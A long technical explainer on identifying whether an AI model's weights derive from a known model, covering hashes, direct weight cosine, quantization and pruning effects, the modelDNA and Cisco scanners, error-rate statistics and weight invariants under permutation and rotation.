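# Recognising a known AI model from its weights after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization or merging

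## Why a file hash fails, and what counts as the same model

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A mid-sized language model has several billion, and a short program produces the model's text by multiplying and adding them. Many developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further, compress it, cut parts out or blend it with another model, then publish the result under a new name. Researchers who study model provenance try to trace a model's lineage, meaning which models it was derived from. An examiner compares a known model with a suspect model to decide whether the second descends from the first.

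Most published models are on Hugging Face, a hosting site. It had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026), and its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in late October. Uploaders can name a parent model in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. When Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues tried to map the site's family tree in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), the site held about 1.5 million models but had labels for only 400,000 parent-to-child links. They put the unknown part of the tree at over 60%, mainly because uploaders leave the parent out. Some models have no parent to name because they were trained from scratch. But Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 170,000 derivatives by December 2026, according to Hugging Face figures in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

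Licence holders have the most obvious interest in filling the gaps. Even permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 require people who redistribute a model to keep its copyright notice, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a model that had a proper one. Owners of leaked weights want to recognise copies (Mistral's leaked Miqu-70B is the usual example, though it turned out to descend from Meta's Llama 2-70B). Hosting sites need a way to settle accusations of copying, as in the 2025 dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from a Qwen model. Regulators and auditors may want to know whose model a product is built on. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models above 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to another Hugging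 Face report, cited in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

### What a hash can and cannot detect

The standard way to check whether two files are identical is to compare their cryptographic hashes. SHA-256, for instance, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. According to NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the US government standard that defines the algorithm, any change to the input will very probably give a different digest, and finding two inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible.

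Suppose one weight among seven billion has the value 0.1. In the 32-bit number format, its bytes are 3DCCCCCD. If someone rounds this weight to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, and writes it back, the bytes become 3DCD0000 and the value becomes 0.10009765625. No user would notice this change of a tenth of one percent, but it flips about half of the digest's 256 bits. Written as 64 hexadecimal characters, the old and new digests will match in about four places, as two random strings would.

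A file's hash can change even when none of the weights do. Files in the common safetensors format begin with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. Renaming a block or splitting the file in two changes the bytes, and therefore the hash.

A matching hash is thus close to conclusive, while a mismatch gives the examiner almost no information. Matches do occur, because people download popular models and upload them again unchanged, as Horwitz and colleagues observed. But a hash can't show how similar two models are. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a copy of the model Mistral-7B, compressed to roughly 4 bits per weight, with the original and with an unrelated model of the same shape. They used the direct weight cosine, which compares two models' weights position by position and gives 1 for proportional lists of numbers and about 0 for unrelated ones.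 The copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against the unrelated model, whereas a hash comparison would give a mismatch in both cases.

Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash, address the same problem in image matching. They aim to give similar pictures similar codes (*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, 2021). *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) applies the idea to model weights and tests it on eight image-recognition architectures. Work on large language models mostly computes a similarity score from the weights or the model's behaviour instead of producing a short code.

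### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2-7B, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. Each row is a vector, and the rest of the network works on the vectors for the tokens in the text.

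This vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 2-7B), each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes a correction f(x) from the vector x and adds it, giving x + f(x). The running sum is called the residual stream. Since every block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates has to represent the same thing in every block.

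Attention moves information between tokens using four matrices, Q, K, V and O. The first three turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to one. The model averages the values by those shares, and O maps the average back into the residual stream. Most models also rotate the queries and keys before taking the dot products, by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. This is called rotary position embedding, or RoPE.

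The feed-forward block treats each token separately. In the form that most language models now use, it has a gate matrix G, an up matrix U and a down matrix D, and it computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Gx and Ux are longer than x, with 11,008 entries in Llama 2-7B, and engineers call those entries hidden units. Their order is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the rows of G and U and shuffles the columns of D to match, the block gives exactly the same output from a different-looking file. Such a change is a function-preserving rewrite.

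Normalisation comes before each block. The usual kind, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Each layer has a few thousand gains, compared with about 200 million numbers in its matrices.

### What each modification does to the stored numbers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations or code. It changes a weight matrix W to W + Δ, where Δ is normally small compared with W. Any entry may change, but the matrix shapes and the order of units stay the same. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a direct weight cosine of 0.9998 between Llama 2-7B and Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a community fine-tune of it. By that number alone, the fine-tune looks closer to its parent than the compressed Mistral copy is to its own parent.

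Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, or LoRA, takes fewer computing resources. The developer freezes W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA serves as Δ. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Some developers publish only the adapter, a file that contains none of the parent's weights but can't be used without them. Others add BA to W before publishing, which slightly changes nearly every entry in W.

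Continued pretraining uses the same mechanism at a much larger scale, so Δ can grow far larger. The mathematics model Llemma started from Llama 2 and was trained on 750 billion more tokens, which is 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget according to *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on up to 5.5 trillion extra tokens.

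Quantization rounds the weights to a coarser grid to save memory. A typical 4-bit scheme splits the weights into small blocks, stores one scale s per block, and replaces each weight w with one of sixteen whole numbers q, chosen so that s times q is close to w. Once unpacked, the matrix has the same shape as before and values close to the originals, but it contains few distinct values. This and the lower-precision number type make quantized files fairly easy to spot.

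Pruning removes weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual entries to zero, often the smallest ones, and leaves every matrix the same size. Structured pruning deletes whole hidden units, attention heads or layers. The matrices shrink, and row 500 may become row 430, so a position-by-position comparison would match the wrong rows. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B this way and training what was left. A claim that a method "survives pruning" therefore depends on what the testers cut. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), for example, applies structured pruning only to the feed-forward blocks of layers 4 to 30, so a comparison of attention matrices would be unaffected.

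Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case as αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂. The parents are usually fine-tunes of one shared base, since averaging unrelated models tends to produce nonsense. *From Bits to Beliefs* varies the share α from 0.1 to 0.9, so the known model may supply as little as one tenth of the mixture or as much as nine tenths. A merged model also has more than one parent, so lineage is not strictly a tree.

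Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward blocks per layer and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The developer copies the original gate, up and down matrices into each new expert, adds an untrained router and resumes training. The experts start out identical and diverge during training. Depth upscaling, a related method, repeats a stretch of layers. SOLAR-10.7B went from 32 layers to 48 this way, so a tool that matches layers by number can no longer match them all.

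### Derived and independent models

A model still descends from its original after any of these operations, however different it looks or behaves. Two models can also give very similar answers without having a common origin. A definition therefore has to rest on a model's history, and the usable part is where the weights started. Training from scratch begins with random numbers. Zhu and colleagues write a finished model as θ = A(θ⁰), where θ⁰ is the starting weights and A is everything done to them afterwards, including the choice of data. Their null hypothesis is that the weights of two models are statistically independent, which holds when each model had its own random start. A derived model is one whose θ⁰ came from another model's weights.

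*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction in its instructions to human annotators. A model counts as derived if its makers took another model's weights and then trained, quantized or merged them. Using the same architecture or code is not enough.

Under the statistical version, rejecting independence shows that two models share an origin but not which came first, because independence is symmetric. If two companies each fine-tune Llama 2, the test will reject independence between their models even though neither company copied the other. In a dispute, the examiner therefore needs further evidence to establish which model came first, such as release dates or a comparison with the common ancestor.

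A distilled model counts as independent. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on text or probabilities produced by an existing model, the teacher. The student may pick up much of the teacher's skill and phrasing, but its weights started from their own random values, and no position in its matrices corresponds to a position in the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that, by construction, no weight-based method can detect distillation. Comparing weights therefore won't help a company show that a rival trained on its model's answers. But if the developer first prunes the teacher and then distils into what remains, the student is a derived model, because it began with the teacher's weights.

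### Three levels of access

How an examiner can compare two models depends on what the suspect model's owner has released. If the weights are available, the examiner can compare them directly without running either model. The examiner can also feed both models the same set of inputs, called a probe set, and compare their activations, the numbers each model computes on the way to an answer. In practice this also requires the weights, or an owner willing to run the inputs and share the results. If the suspect is available only through a paid service or a chat window, the examiner sees only its outputs, which sometimes include probabilities for each token but are often just text. Zeng and colleagues consider output-only methods the most fragile, because a round of instruction tuning or even a new system prompt (the standing instructions an operator puts before every conversation) can disturb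 the patterns these methods rely on.

At all three levels the examiner relies on a passive fingerprint, which is a measurable trait the model already has. A watermark, by contrast, is a mark the owner trains or writes into the model before release. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) notes that researchers have used "fingerprint" for both, and reserves the word for the passive kind.

### Measuring how often a method is right

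Most methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a match. The true positive rate is the share of derived models that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of independent models that do.

For example, four derived models might score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, and five independent ones 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four derived models and wrongly flags one of the five independent ones, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false positive and still catches the same three derived models. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all four, but the independent model that scored 0.60 is wrongly flagged again.

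AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairings, and the derived model scores higher in 19 of them (the exception pairs a derived model at 0.40 with an independent one at 0.60), so the AUC is 0.95. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

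A method can have a high AUC and still make a damaging number of false accusations, so many papers also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Zeng and colleagues report perfect scores on both measures, from 60 derived and 90 independent pairs. A single false alarm among 90 pairs is already 1.1%, so the test cannot distinguish a method that errs once in 200 cases from one that errs once in 20,000. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false positives among 107 independent pairs. Even if those pairs were a fair random sample, the true false positive rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. That may be tolerable for accusing a single suspect when there is other evidence. But at a rate of just 1%, someone who compared a known model with all three million repositories on Hugging Face would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them.

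## The first check: sampling the file and comparing weights directly

Two files with different hashes may still contain nearly the same numbers, and the examiner can usually find out by comparing a sample. modelDNA, an open-source scanner that Bin Adil and Aamir described in July 2026, takes about two minutes on a laptop to check a model of seven billion weights. It downloads only 100 to 300 MB of the 15 GB file.

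### Reading part of the file

Hugging Face lets a program request any range of bytes from a file, so the scanner starts by reading the safetensors headers, which take up only kilobytes and show where each matrix is stored. Developers name matrices differently, so the scanner translates each name into a standard role, such as attn.q for a query matrix or mlp.down for a down matrix.

It then chooses which weights to read from each matrix by hashing a fixed seed with the matrix's role and layer number, and feeding the result to a pseudorandom generator that picks 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. That makes 524,288 weights per matrix, or one in 32 for a 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix. Llama 2-7B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, so at two bytes per weight the samples total about 235 MB.

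The positions depend on the seed, the role, the layer and the size of the matrix, but not on the weights or the developer's name for the matrix. The scanner therefore samples two models with the same shapes at the same positions, even if different people run it a year apart. It can also plan every download before reading any weights. However, the seed and block size can never change, because samples from new positions could not be compared with the stored ones.

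The scanner computes a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB from the samples and compares it with a register of 37 base models, including members of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Bin Adil and Aamir deliberately included OpenLLaMA, which was trained independently but has the same matrix shapes as Llama, so a scanner that only recognised architectures would confuse the two.

### What the scanner compares

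The direct weight cosine over the sampled positions is the simplest of the four measurements and the most decisive for an ordinary fine-tune, but it only works if both models have matrices of the same shape.

Another measurement uses only the spread of the weights in each layer. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compute the standard deviation of the entries in one type of matrix, such as the query matrix, for every layer, which gives a curve with one point per layer. They rescale each curve to mean zero and variance one, then compute the correlation between two models' curves. The curve's shape stays stable through long further training, even as individual weights drift.

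Unrelated models have similar curves too. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most correlations lay between 0.3 and 0.7, while those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Their best-known result is an average correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B. They took it as evidence that Huawei had built its model from Qwen's, but Huawei denied doing so. A curve with a few dozen points is much more likely to match by chance than half a million weights are, and Zeng and colleagues warn in the AWM paper that such statistics may produce false positives.

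The scanner also compares normalisation gains and biases, which are few enough to read in full and stay recognisable after heavy training. But they are easy to disguise, so Yoon and colleagues preferred attention matrices. A developer can multiply the gains into the matrices that follow and set every gain to one without changing the model's outputs.

Finally, modelDNA compares singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. Reordering or rotating a matrix's units changes its entries but not its singular values. The scanner keeps the 32 largest for a selection of layers. Its fast mode estimates them from a band of 192 rows in every fourth layer. This makes the comparison less robust to reordering, because shuffling the rows changes which ones fall in the band. The slower full mode computes the values exactly.

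The scanner combines the four results using a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. When it can't compute one of them, it substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, which pulls the result towards "unrelated". Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a similar open-source scanner released in April 2026, leaves the missing measurement out and scales up the rest. Suppose two measurements count equally, one gives 0.9 and the other is missing, and unrelated models average 0.1 on the missing one. Substituting the average gives 0.5, and leaving it out gives 0.9. Substitution is safer if a false accusation is worse than missing a real relationship.

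Cisco's kit uses five measurements of the weights, including two from the embedding table, which modelDNA doesn't sample. It also inspects the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but leaves that result out of the score. StableLM and Pythia, for example, share a tokenizer although neither descends from the other, so counting it would produce false positives, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). But if two models' configuration files, which describe their architecture, match closely enough, the kit reports a confirmed match and takes the final score from the configuration alone. Cisco notes in its announcement that a configuration file can't show whether a developer copied the weights or trained new ones, so the kit could flag someone who had only reused a published configuration.

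### Why the direct cosine separates models

For two lists of weights a and b, the cosine is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a = (3, −1, 2) and a slightly altered copy b = (3.1, −0.9, 2.0). The products add up to 14.2, the lengths multiply to 14.21, and the cosine is 0.999. If the copy lists the same three numbers in the order (−0.9, 2.0, 3.1), the products add up to only 1.5 and the cosine drops to 0.11.

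In two independently trained models, the weights at a given position are unrelated. Weights are positive about as often as negative, so the products of paired weights are too, and they mostly cancel when added. The size of the sum of n products typically grows in proportion to √n, while the cosine's denominator grows in proportion to n. The cosine therefore scatters around zero with a spread of about 1/√n, which is about 0.0014 for 524,288 positions.

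A derived model behaves differently because its weights are the parent's weights plus some change. Write the parent's weights as w and the change as e, and let r be the ratio of their mean squares, which engineers would call the ratio of their power. If the change is uncorrelated with the weights, then

cos(w, w + e) = 1/√(1 + r)

A change with 1% of the original weights' power lowers the cosine only to 0.995. A change with as much power as the original weights would still leave it at 0.71, hundreds of times the spread expected for independent models.

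The direct cosine comes from Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, better known as HuRef. They compared Meta's first LLaMA-7B with ten of its descendants, including chat models, a model with image input and two that other developers had extended to Chinese. All ten scored between 0.9958 and 0.9998. Four independent models of the same size scored between 0.0095 and 0.0151. The highest was Llama 2, which is also from Meta and has much the same design.

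Those four scores are small, but much larger than the theory predicts. With seven billion positions the spread should be about 0.00001, and Llama 2's score of 0.0151 is more than a thousand times that. Anyone who relied on the formula alone would conclude that Llama 2 descends from LLaMA. Real weights evidently don't average exactly to zero or vary independently. Normalisation gains may explain part of the excess, because they are nearly all positive in every model, so their products don't cancel.

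A sensible threshold therefore has to come from measurements on unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of measurements. Across 588 unrelated pairs from seven model families, the direct cosine averaged 0.034, and no pair reached 0.5. Across 84 related pairs, it averaged 0.906, but seven pairs fell below 0.5 and would have been missed at that threshold.

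The HuRef experiments also tested whether a model can move away from its parent's weights and still work. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instruction data while penalising similarity to the original weights. The average benchmark score had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3 when the cosine reached 0.97, and to 33.4, close to guessing, when it reached 0.87. They concluded that a model can hardly keep its parent's abilities without keeping a high cosine. That holds for this penalty and a short round of fine-tuning, but not in general. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, works well even though Tang and colleagues measured a cosine of only 0.53 between the two models.

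### Quantized copies

Many people run models from GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, and these files often contain quantized weights. modelDNA can sample them at the same positions as the originals. GGUF packs a fixed number of weights into a fixed number of bytes, so the scanner can calculate which bytes it needs. In the common 4-bit type Q4_K, 256 weights occupy 144 bytes. One sample block of 16,384 weights therefore takes about 9,200 bytes, compared with 32,768 in a 16-bit file. The scanner fetches those bytes, converts them back into ordinary numbers with llama.cpp's method and trims the ends.

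For Llama-type models, the program that converts a model to GGUF reorders the rows of the query and key matrices. The scanner has to undo this before comparing weights, or it will compare the wrong rows and miss a copy that no one tried to disguise.

For the 4-bit Mistral-7B copy mentioned earlier, the scanner read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB file. Its cosine of 0.998 with the original shows how much damage the rounding did. Solving the formula for r gives

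r = 1/0.998² − 1 ≈ 0.004

so the rounding noise has about 0.4% of the power of the weights. Taking the square root, a typical error is about 6% of the size of a typical weight.

The design of the format gives a similar figure. Q4_K rounds weights in groups of 32. If the weights are normally distributed, the largest and smallest in a group differ by about 4.1 standard deviations on average. Sixteen levels divide this range into 15 steps of about 0.27 standard deviations. Rounding to evenly spaced levels gives a mean squared error of the step squared divided by 12, which here is about 0.6% of the weights' variance. The measured noise is a little lower, partly because these files store some matrices at 6 bits.

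The formula doesn't depend on what caused the change, and so a light fine-tune can produce the same cosine as a 4-bit copy. Tang and colleagues measured these values for descendants of Llama 2-7B:

| Fine-tuned model | Training tokens | Direct weight cosine | Implied power of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7b | 5 million | 0.9980 | 0.40% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7b | 370 million | 0.9986 | 0.28% |
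| WizardMath-7b | 1.8 billion | 0.9996 | 0.08% |

The finance model and the 4-bit Mistral copy both score 0.998 against their parents, although training produced one and rounding produced the other. The table also shows that the number of training tokens is a poor guide to how far the weights moved. WizardMath was trained on 360 times as much text as the finance model, but its weights changed less.

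modelDNA labels a deeply quantized copy as a fine-tune and adds a note that it could be either. Bin Adil and Aamir also report the opposite mistake. Nous-Hermes, the Llama 2 fine-tune with a cosine of 0.9998, came out as a quantized copy. Its file uses a different 16-bit format from Llama 2's, and the scanner treats a cosine above 0.999 between two formats as a sign that someone merely converted the numbers. It named the right parent all the same. A licence holder may not care about the difference, but a customer who wants to know whether the model's behaviour has changed probably will.

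Bin Adil and Aamir suggest examining the differences between the two sets of weights instead of relying on a cosine threshold. Unpacked 4-bit weights have few distinct values, which would reveal the rounding, but a developer may have fine-tuned the model before rounding it.

### How often the scan is right

A lineage scanner is supposed to check Hugging Face metadata, so a benchmark for it needs models whose parents are known from another source. For LineageBench, Bin Adil and Aamir chose 15 models whose publishers document the parent in technical reports, release notes or model cards. They include community fine-tunes such as Zephyr-7B-β, official chat versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, and two programming models with continued pretraining, Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder. The scanner compares each model with eight candidate parents and has to rank the true parent first.

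Thirteen of the models count as positives. The 107 negatives pair these models with candidates from other families, or pair candidates from different families. The scanner separated the two groups without error and identified the right parent all 13 times. Its lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, for the chat version of Gemma 2B, and its highest for a wrong parent was 0.66. The two programming models scored at least 0.979. Code Llama's direct cosine is only about 0.53, so the other measurements probably contributed to its high score.

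Thirteen positives are too few to establish a detection rate. Even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result as no errors at this scale and plan to expand the benchmark to 300 pairs. They fitted the probability formula on artificial models, so the ranking of candidates is more trustworthy than any exact probability.

The choice of cases also affects the score. Bin Adil and Aamir left out pairs such as Zephyr and Mistral-7B v0.3, because Zephyr descends from v0.1 and the two Mistral versions are themselves related. That is reasonable, but it means the benchmark doesn't test whether the scanner can tell a parent from its siblings. They also scored two difficult models separately, an enlarged model and a copy in a packed 4-bit format, and expected the scanner to abstain on both. If those counted as misses, the scanner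 would have caught 13 of 15.

Cisco tested its kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, and it misclassified four. The errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, or rebuilding the whole vocabulary. But if a distilled model starts from random weights, it is independent of the original, and "unrelated" would be the right answer. The kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture.

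### What a register has to store

An examiner who wants to check suspects against many known models needs a stored record of each. Keeping the complete weights quickly becomes impractical. Tang and colleagues calculated how much space different methods need per model, in mebibytes (MiB, about 1.05 million bytes):

| Stored for each model | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-70B | Kimi K2 (1,043 billion weights) |
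|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 26,703 | 267,029 | 3,978,749 |
| HuRef's products of weight matrices | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| Activations from one layer on 200 inputs | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| How activations change from layer to layer on 200 inputs | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Responses to ten sets of concept-related inputs | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The figures for complete weights assume four bytes per weight. Most developers publish 16-bit files, which take half as much space, but a single copy of Kimi K2 would still need about two terabytes.

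HuRef's record is 384 MiB for a model of any size because it always consists of six tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Recording activations on a fixed probe set takes far less space. The trajectory fingerprint that Tang and colleagues propose, which records how the activations change from layer to layer, is below 0.3 MiB for every model they list. But the examiner has to run the suspect model to compare it with an activation record, and running a model the size of Kimi K2 requires a rack of expensive hardware.

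The direct cosine can take less storage and computation than the table suggests. modelDNA's fingerprint is about 1.5 MB and includes some 500,000 sampled weights, enough to estimate the cosine without the original file. All 37 fingerprints in its register fit in a 57 MB download. Fingerprints for a thousand 7-billion-weight models would take up about 1.5 GB, compared with 15 TB for the full files. Cisco's scan first narrows its register of around 150 base models by size, then computes full scores only for plausible candidates.

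The smallest record in the table, at 0.008 MiB, is of little use for telling models apart at the threshold of 0.5. In Tang and colleagues' test, it wrongly matched 98% of unrelated pairs.

### Where the check stops

The depth-upscaled SOLAR-10.7B descends from Mistral 7B, but modelDNA finds no parent for it. SOLAR's developers took layers 1 to 24 of Mistral 7B and placed a copy of layers 9 to 32 on top. Because modelDNA cannot search for which layers correspond, it reports that the layer counts differ.

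To compare models with different numbers of layers, Yoon and colleagues stretch the shorter model's curve of standard deviations to the length of the longer one's. This assumes the extra layers are spread evenly. In SOLAR, layer 25 is a copy of the original layer 9, but stretching would line it up with roughly layer 17. A tool would have to search for the repeated block of layers instead.

GPTQ and AWQ, two common quantization methods for graphics processors, pack several 4-bit weights into each stored integer and keep the scales in separate blocks, so the shape in the header no longer matches the original matrix. Tang and colleagues excluded seven GPTQ models from their test of the direct cosine, and modelDNA doesn't unpack these formats yet. In LineageBench, modelDNA still ranked the true parent of the GPTQ copy first, using the measurements it could make, but it didn't declare a match.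 Bin Adil and Aamir describe the lack of unpacking as missing engineering, not a limit of the method, since their scanner already unpacks GGUF. The scanner also can't read repositories that contain only the older PyTorch .bin files, so they had to leave out four of the 41 base models they had wanted in the register.

Reordering is the more serious problem, because no file converter will reverse it for the examiner. Tang and colleagues shuffled the units of two models in ways that leave the outputs unchanged, then compared each with its own original:

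| Units shuffled | Cosine for Qwen2.5-7B | Cosine for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward hidden units | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Attention dimensions | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Residual-stream coordinates | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| All of these | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The partial scores depend on how much of the model stayed in place. Feed-forward matrices contain about 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, so shuffling their hidden units destroys roughly that share of the match. After the full shuffle, the model scores 0.04 against the original, about the same as an unrelated model, although it gives the same answers. Shuffling requires no training or data. Zeng and colleagues show in the AWM paper that someone can also flip the signs of residual-stream coordinates, or rotate the query and key matrices, and adjust the rest of the model to compensate.

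Bin Adil and Aamir warn that deliberate reordering defeats all of their measurements except the singular values. That seems too pessimistic about the standard deviations, because the spread of a matrix's entries doesn't depend on their order. Rescaling, however, can distort the standard deviation curves. If a developer multiplies one layer's query matrix by ten and divides its key matrix by ten, the attention scores stay the same, but both curves show a false spike or dip at that layer.

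If the direct cosine similarity is near zero but the singular values agree closely, someone may have rearranged the weights of a copied model. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner reports this combination as an anomaly.

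## Quantities that stay the same when weights are rearranged

Shuffling a copied model's weights can bring their cosine similarity with the original's close to zero without changing any of the model's answers. An examiner can try to work out the shuffle and undo it, or compare quantities that the shuffle doesn't affect, called invariants. To find useful invariants, the examiner first needs to know which changes to the weights can leave the answers the same, and the transformer's design rules out many of them.

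### Rewrites inside a block

Let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units of a feed-forward block. If someone replaces G with PG, U with PU and D with DPᵀ, the block computes

DPᵀ(σ(PGx) ⊙ PUx) = DPᵀP(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The first step works because σ acts on each entry separately, so shuffling the entries before or after it gives the same result. The second works because Pᵀ undoes P. Reordering a layer's hidden units therefore changes the weight file but not the model's output. A layer of Llama 2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, so the number of possible orderings has about 39,700 digits.

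A developer can also rescale hidden units. Multiplying a row of U by 5 and dividing the matching column of D by 5 leaves the output unchanged, because Ux enters the formula only as a factor. Rescaling a row of G in the same way would change the output, because σ(5z) is not 5σ(z) for the functions language models use here.

Attention weights can be rearranged even more freely. Each attention block runs several heads in parallel, and each head has its own slice of the four matrices. Within a head, the score between a token with vector x and another with vector y is the dot product of Qx and Ky, which equals xᵀQᵀKy. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with AQ and K with A⁻ᵀK, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, leaves the score unchanged because QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀK = QᵀK. Similarly, for any invertible matrix B, replacing V with BV and O with OB⁻¹ leaves OV unchanged.

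### What rotary encoding and normalisation rule out

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) removes most of this freedom for Q and K. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. For two tokens t positions apart, the score becomes xᵀQᵀRₜKy, where Rₜ is the rotation for that distance. The rewrite now has to cancel for every distance, so Aᵀ must commute with every Rₜ. This means A can only rotate and possibly rescale each pair separately. In Llama 2-7B, a head has 128 coordinates, or 64 pairs, so the number of free parameters in A drops from 16,384 to 128. RoPE doesn't touch values, so V and O keep their full freedom.

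Normalisation limits how the residual stream can be rewritten. Consider replacing every stream vector x with Tx and adjusting all the matrices that read from the stream or write to it. RMSNorm divides each vector by its root mean square, so T must change the length of every vector by the same factor, which leaves rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. A general rotation mixes coordinates that had different gains, and no single gain on a new coordinate can reproduce them all. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs avoids this problem because it doesn't mix them.

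Zeng and colleagues combine these restrictions in the AWM paper. Let Π stand for a reordering of the stream's coordinates with sign flips, c for a scaling factor, and R for the rotations that RoPE allows. The embedding table E and the query and key matrices of a derived model then take the form

E′ = cEΠ + error

Q′ = (1/c)RQΠ + error

K′ = (1/c)RKΠ + error

The error term covers everything that isn't a rewrite, such as fine-tuning or pruning. The theory was checked by applying scaling, reordering, sign flips and rotations separately to five models, including Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The method, which works out Π from the embeddings before comparing Q and K, gave a similarity of 100% in all 20 cases.

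The list omits the rescaling that RoPE permits, such as multiplying a pair of query coordinates by ten and dividing the matching key coordinates by ten. More importantly, it assumes that the gains stay separate from the matrices. The model only uses Q together with the gains, as Q·diag(g), where diag(g) has the gains on its diagonal. A developer can therefore multiply the gains into the matrices and reset them to one, after which RMSNorm no longer prevents anyone from rotating the entire stream. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) argues that learned gains make such rotations impossible in Llama and Mistral models, but this is only true while the gains remain separate.

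An examiner can undo the first half of this trick by multiplying the gains into the matrices of both models before comparing them. This doesn't undo the rotation, so an invariant must also stay the same under rotation.

### A product that cancels the rewrite

The simplest invariants are the products QᵀK and OV. In the following example, an attention head has one pair of coordinates. A developer rotates the pair by 90 degrees, doubles the queries and halves the keys, which RoPE allows. Each bracket is one row of a matrix.

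| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Q | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (0, −2), (2, 4) |
| K | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0) |
| QᵀK | (1, 0), (3, 1) | (1, 0), (3, 1) |

The 3 in the product, for instance, comes from the second column of Q and the first column of K. The original weights give 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the rewritten weights give (−2) × (−0.5) + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The product is identical even though the cosine between the old and new Q is exactly zero, as is the cosine between the old and new K.

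QᵀK still depends on the order of the residual stream's coordinates. *HuRef*, which also introduced the direct cosine, removes this dependence by placing the product between two copies of the embedding table:

EQᵀKEᵀ

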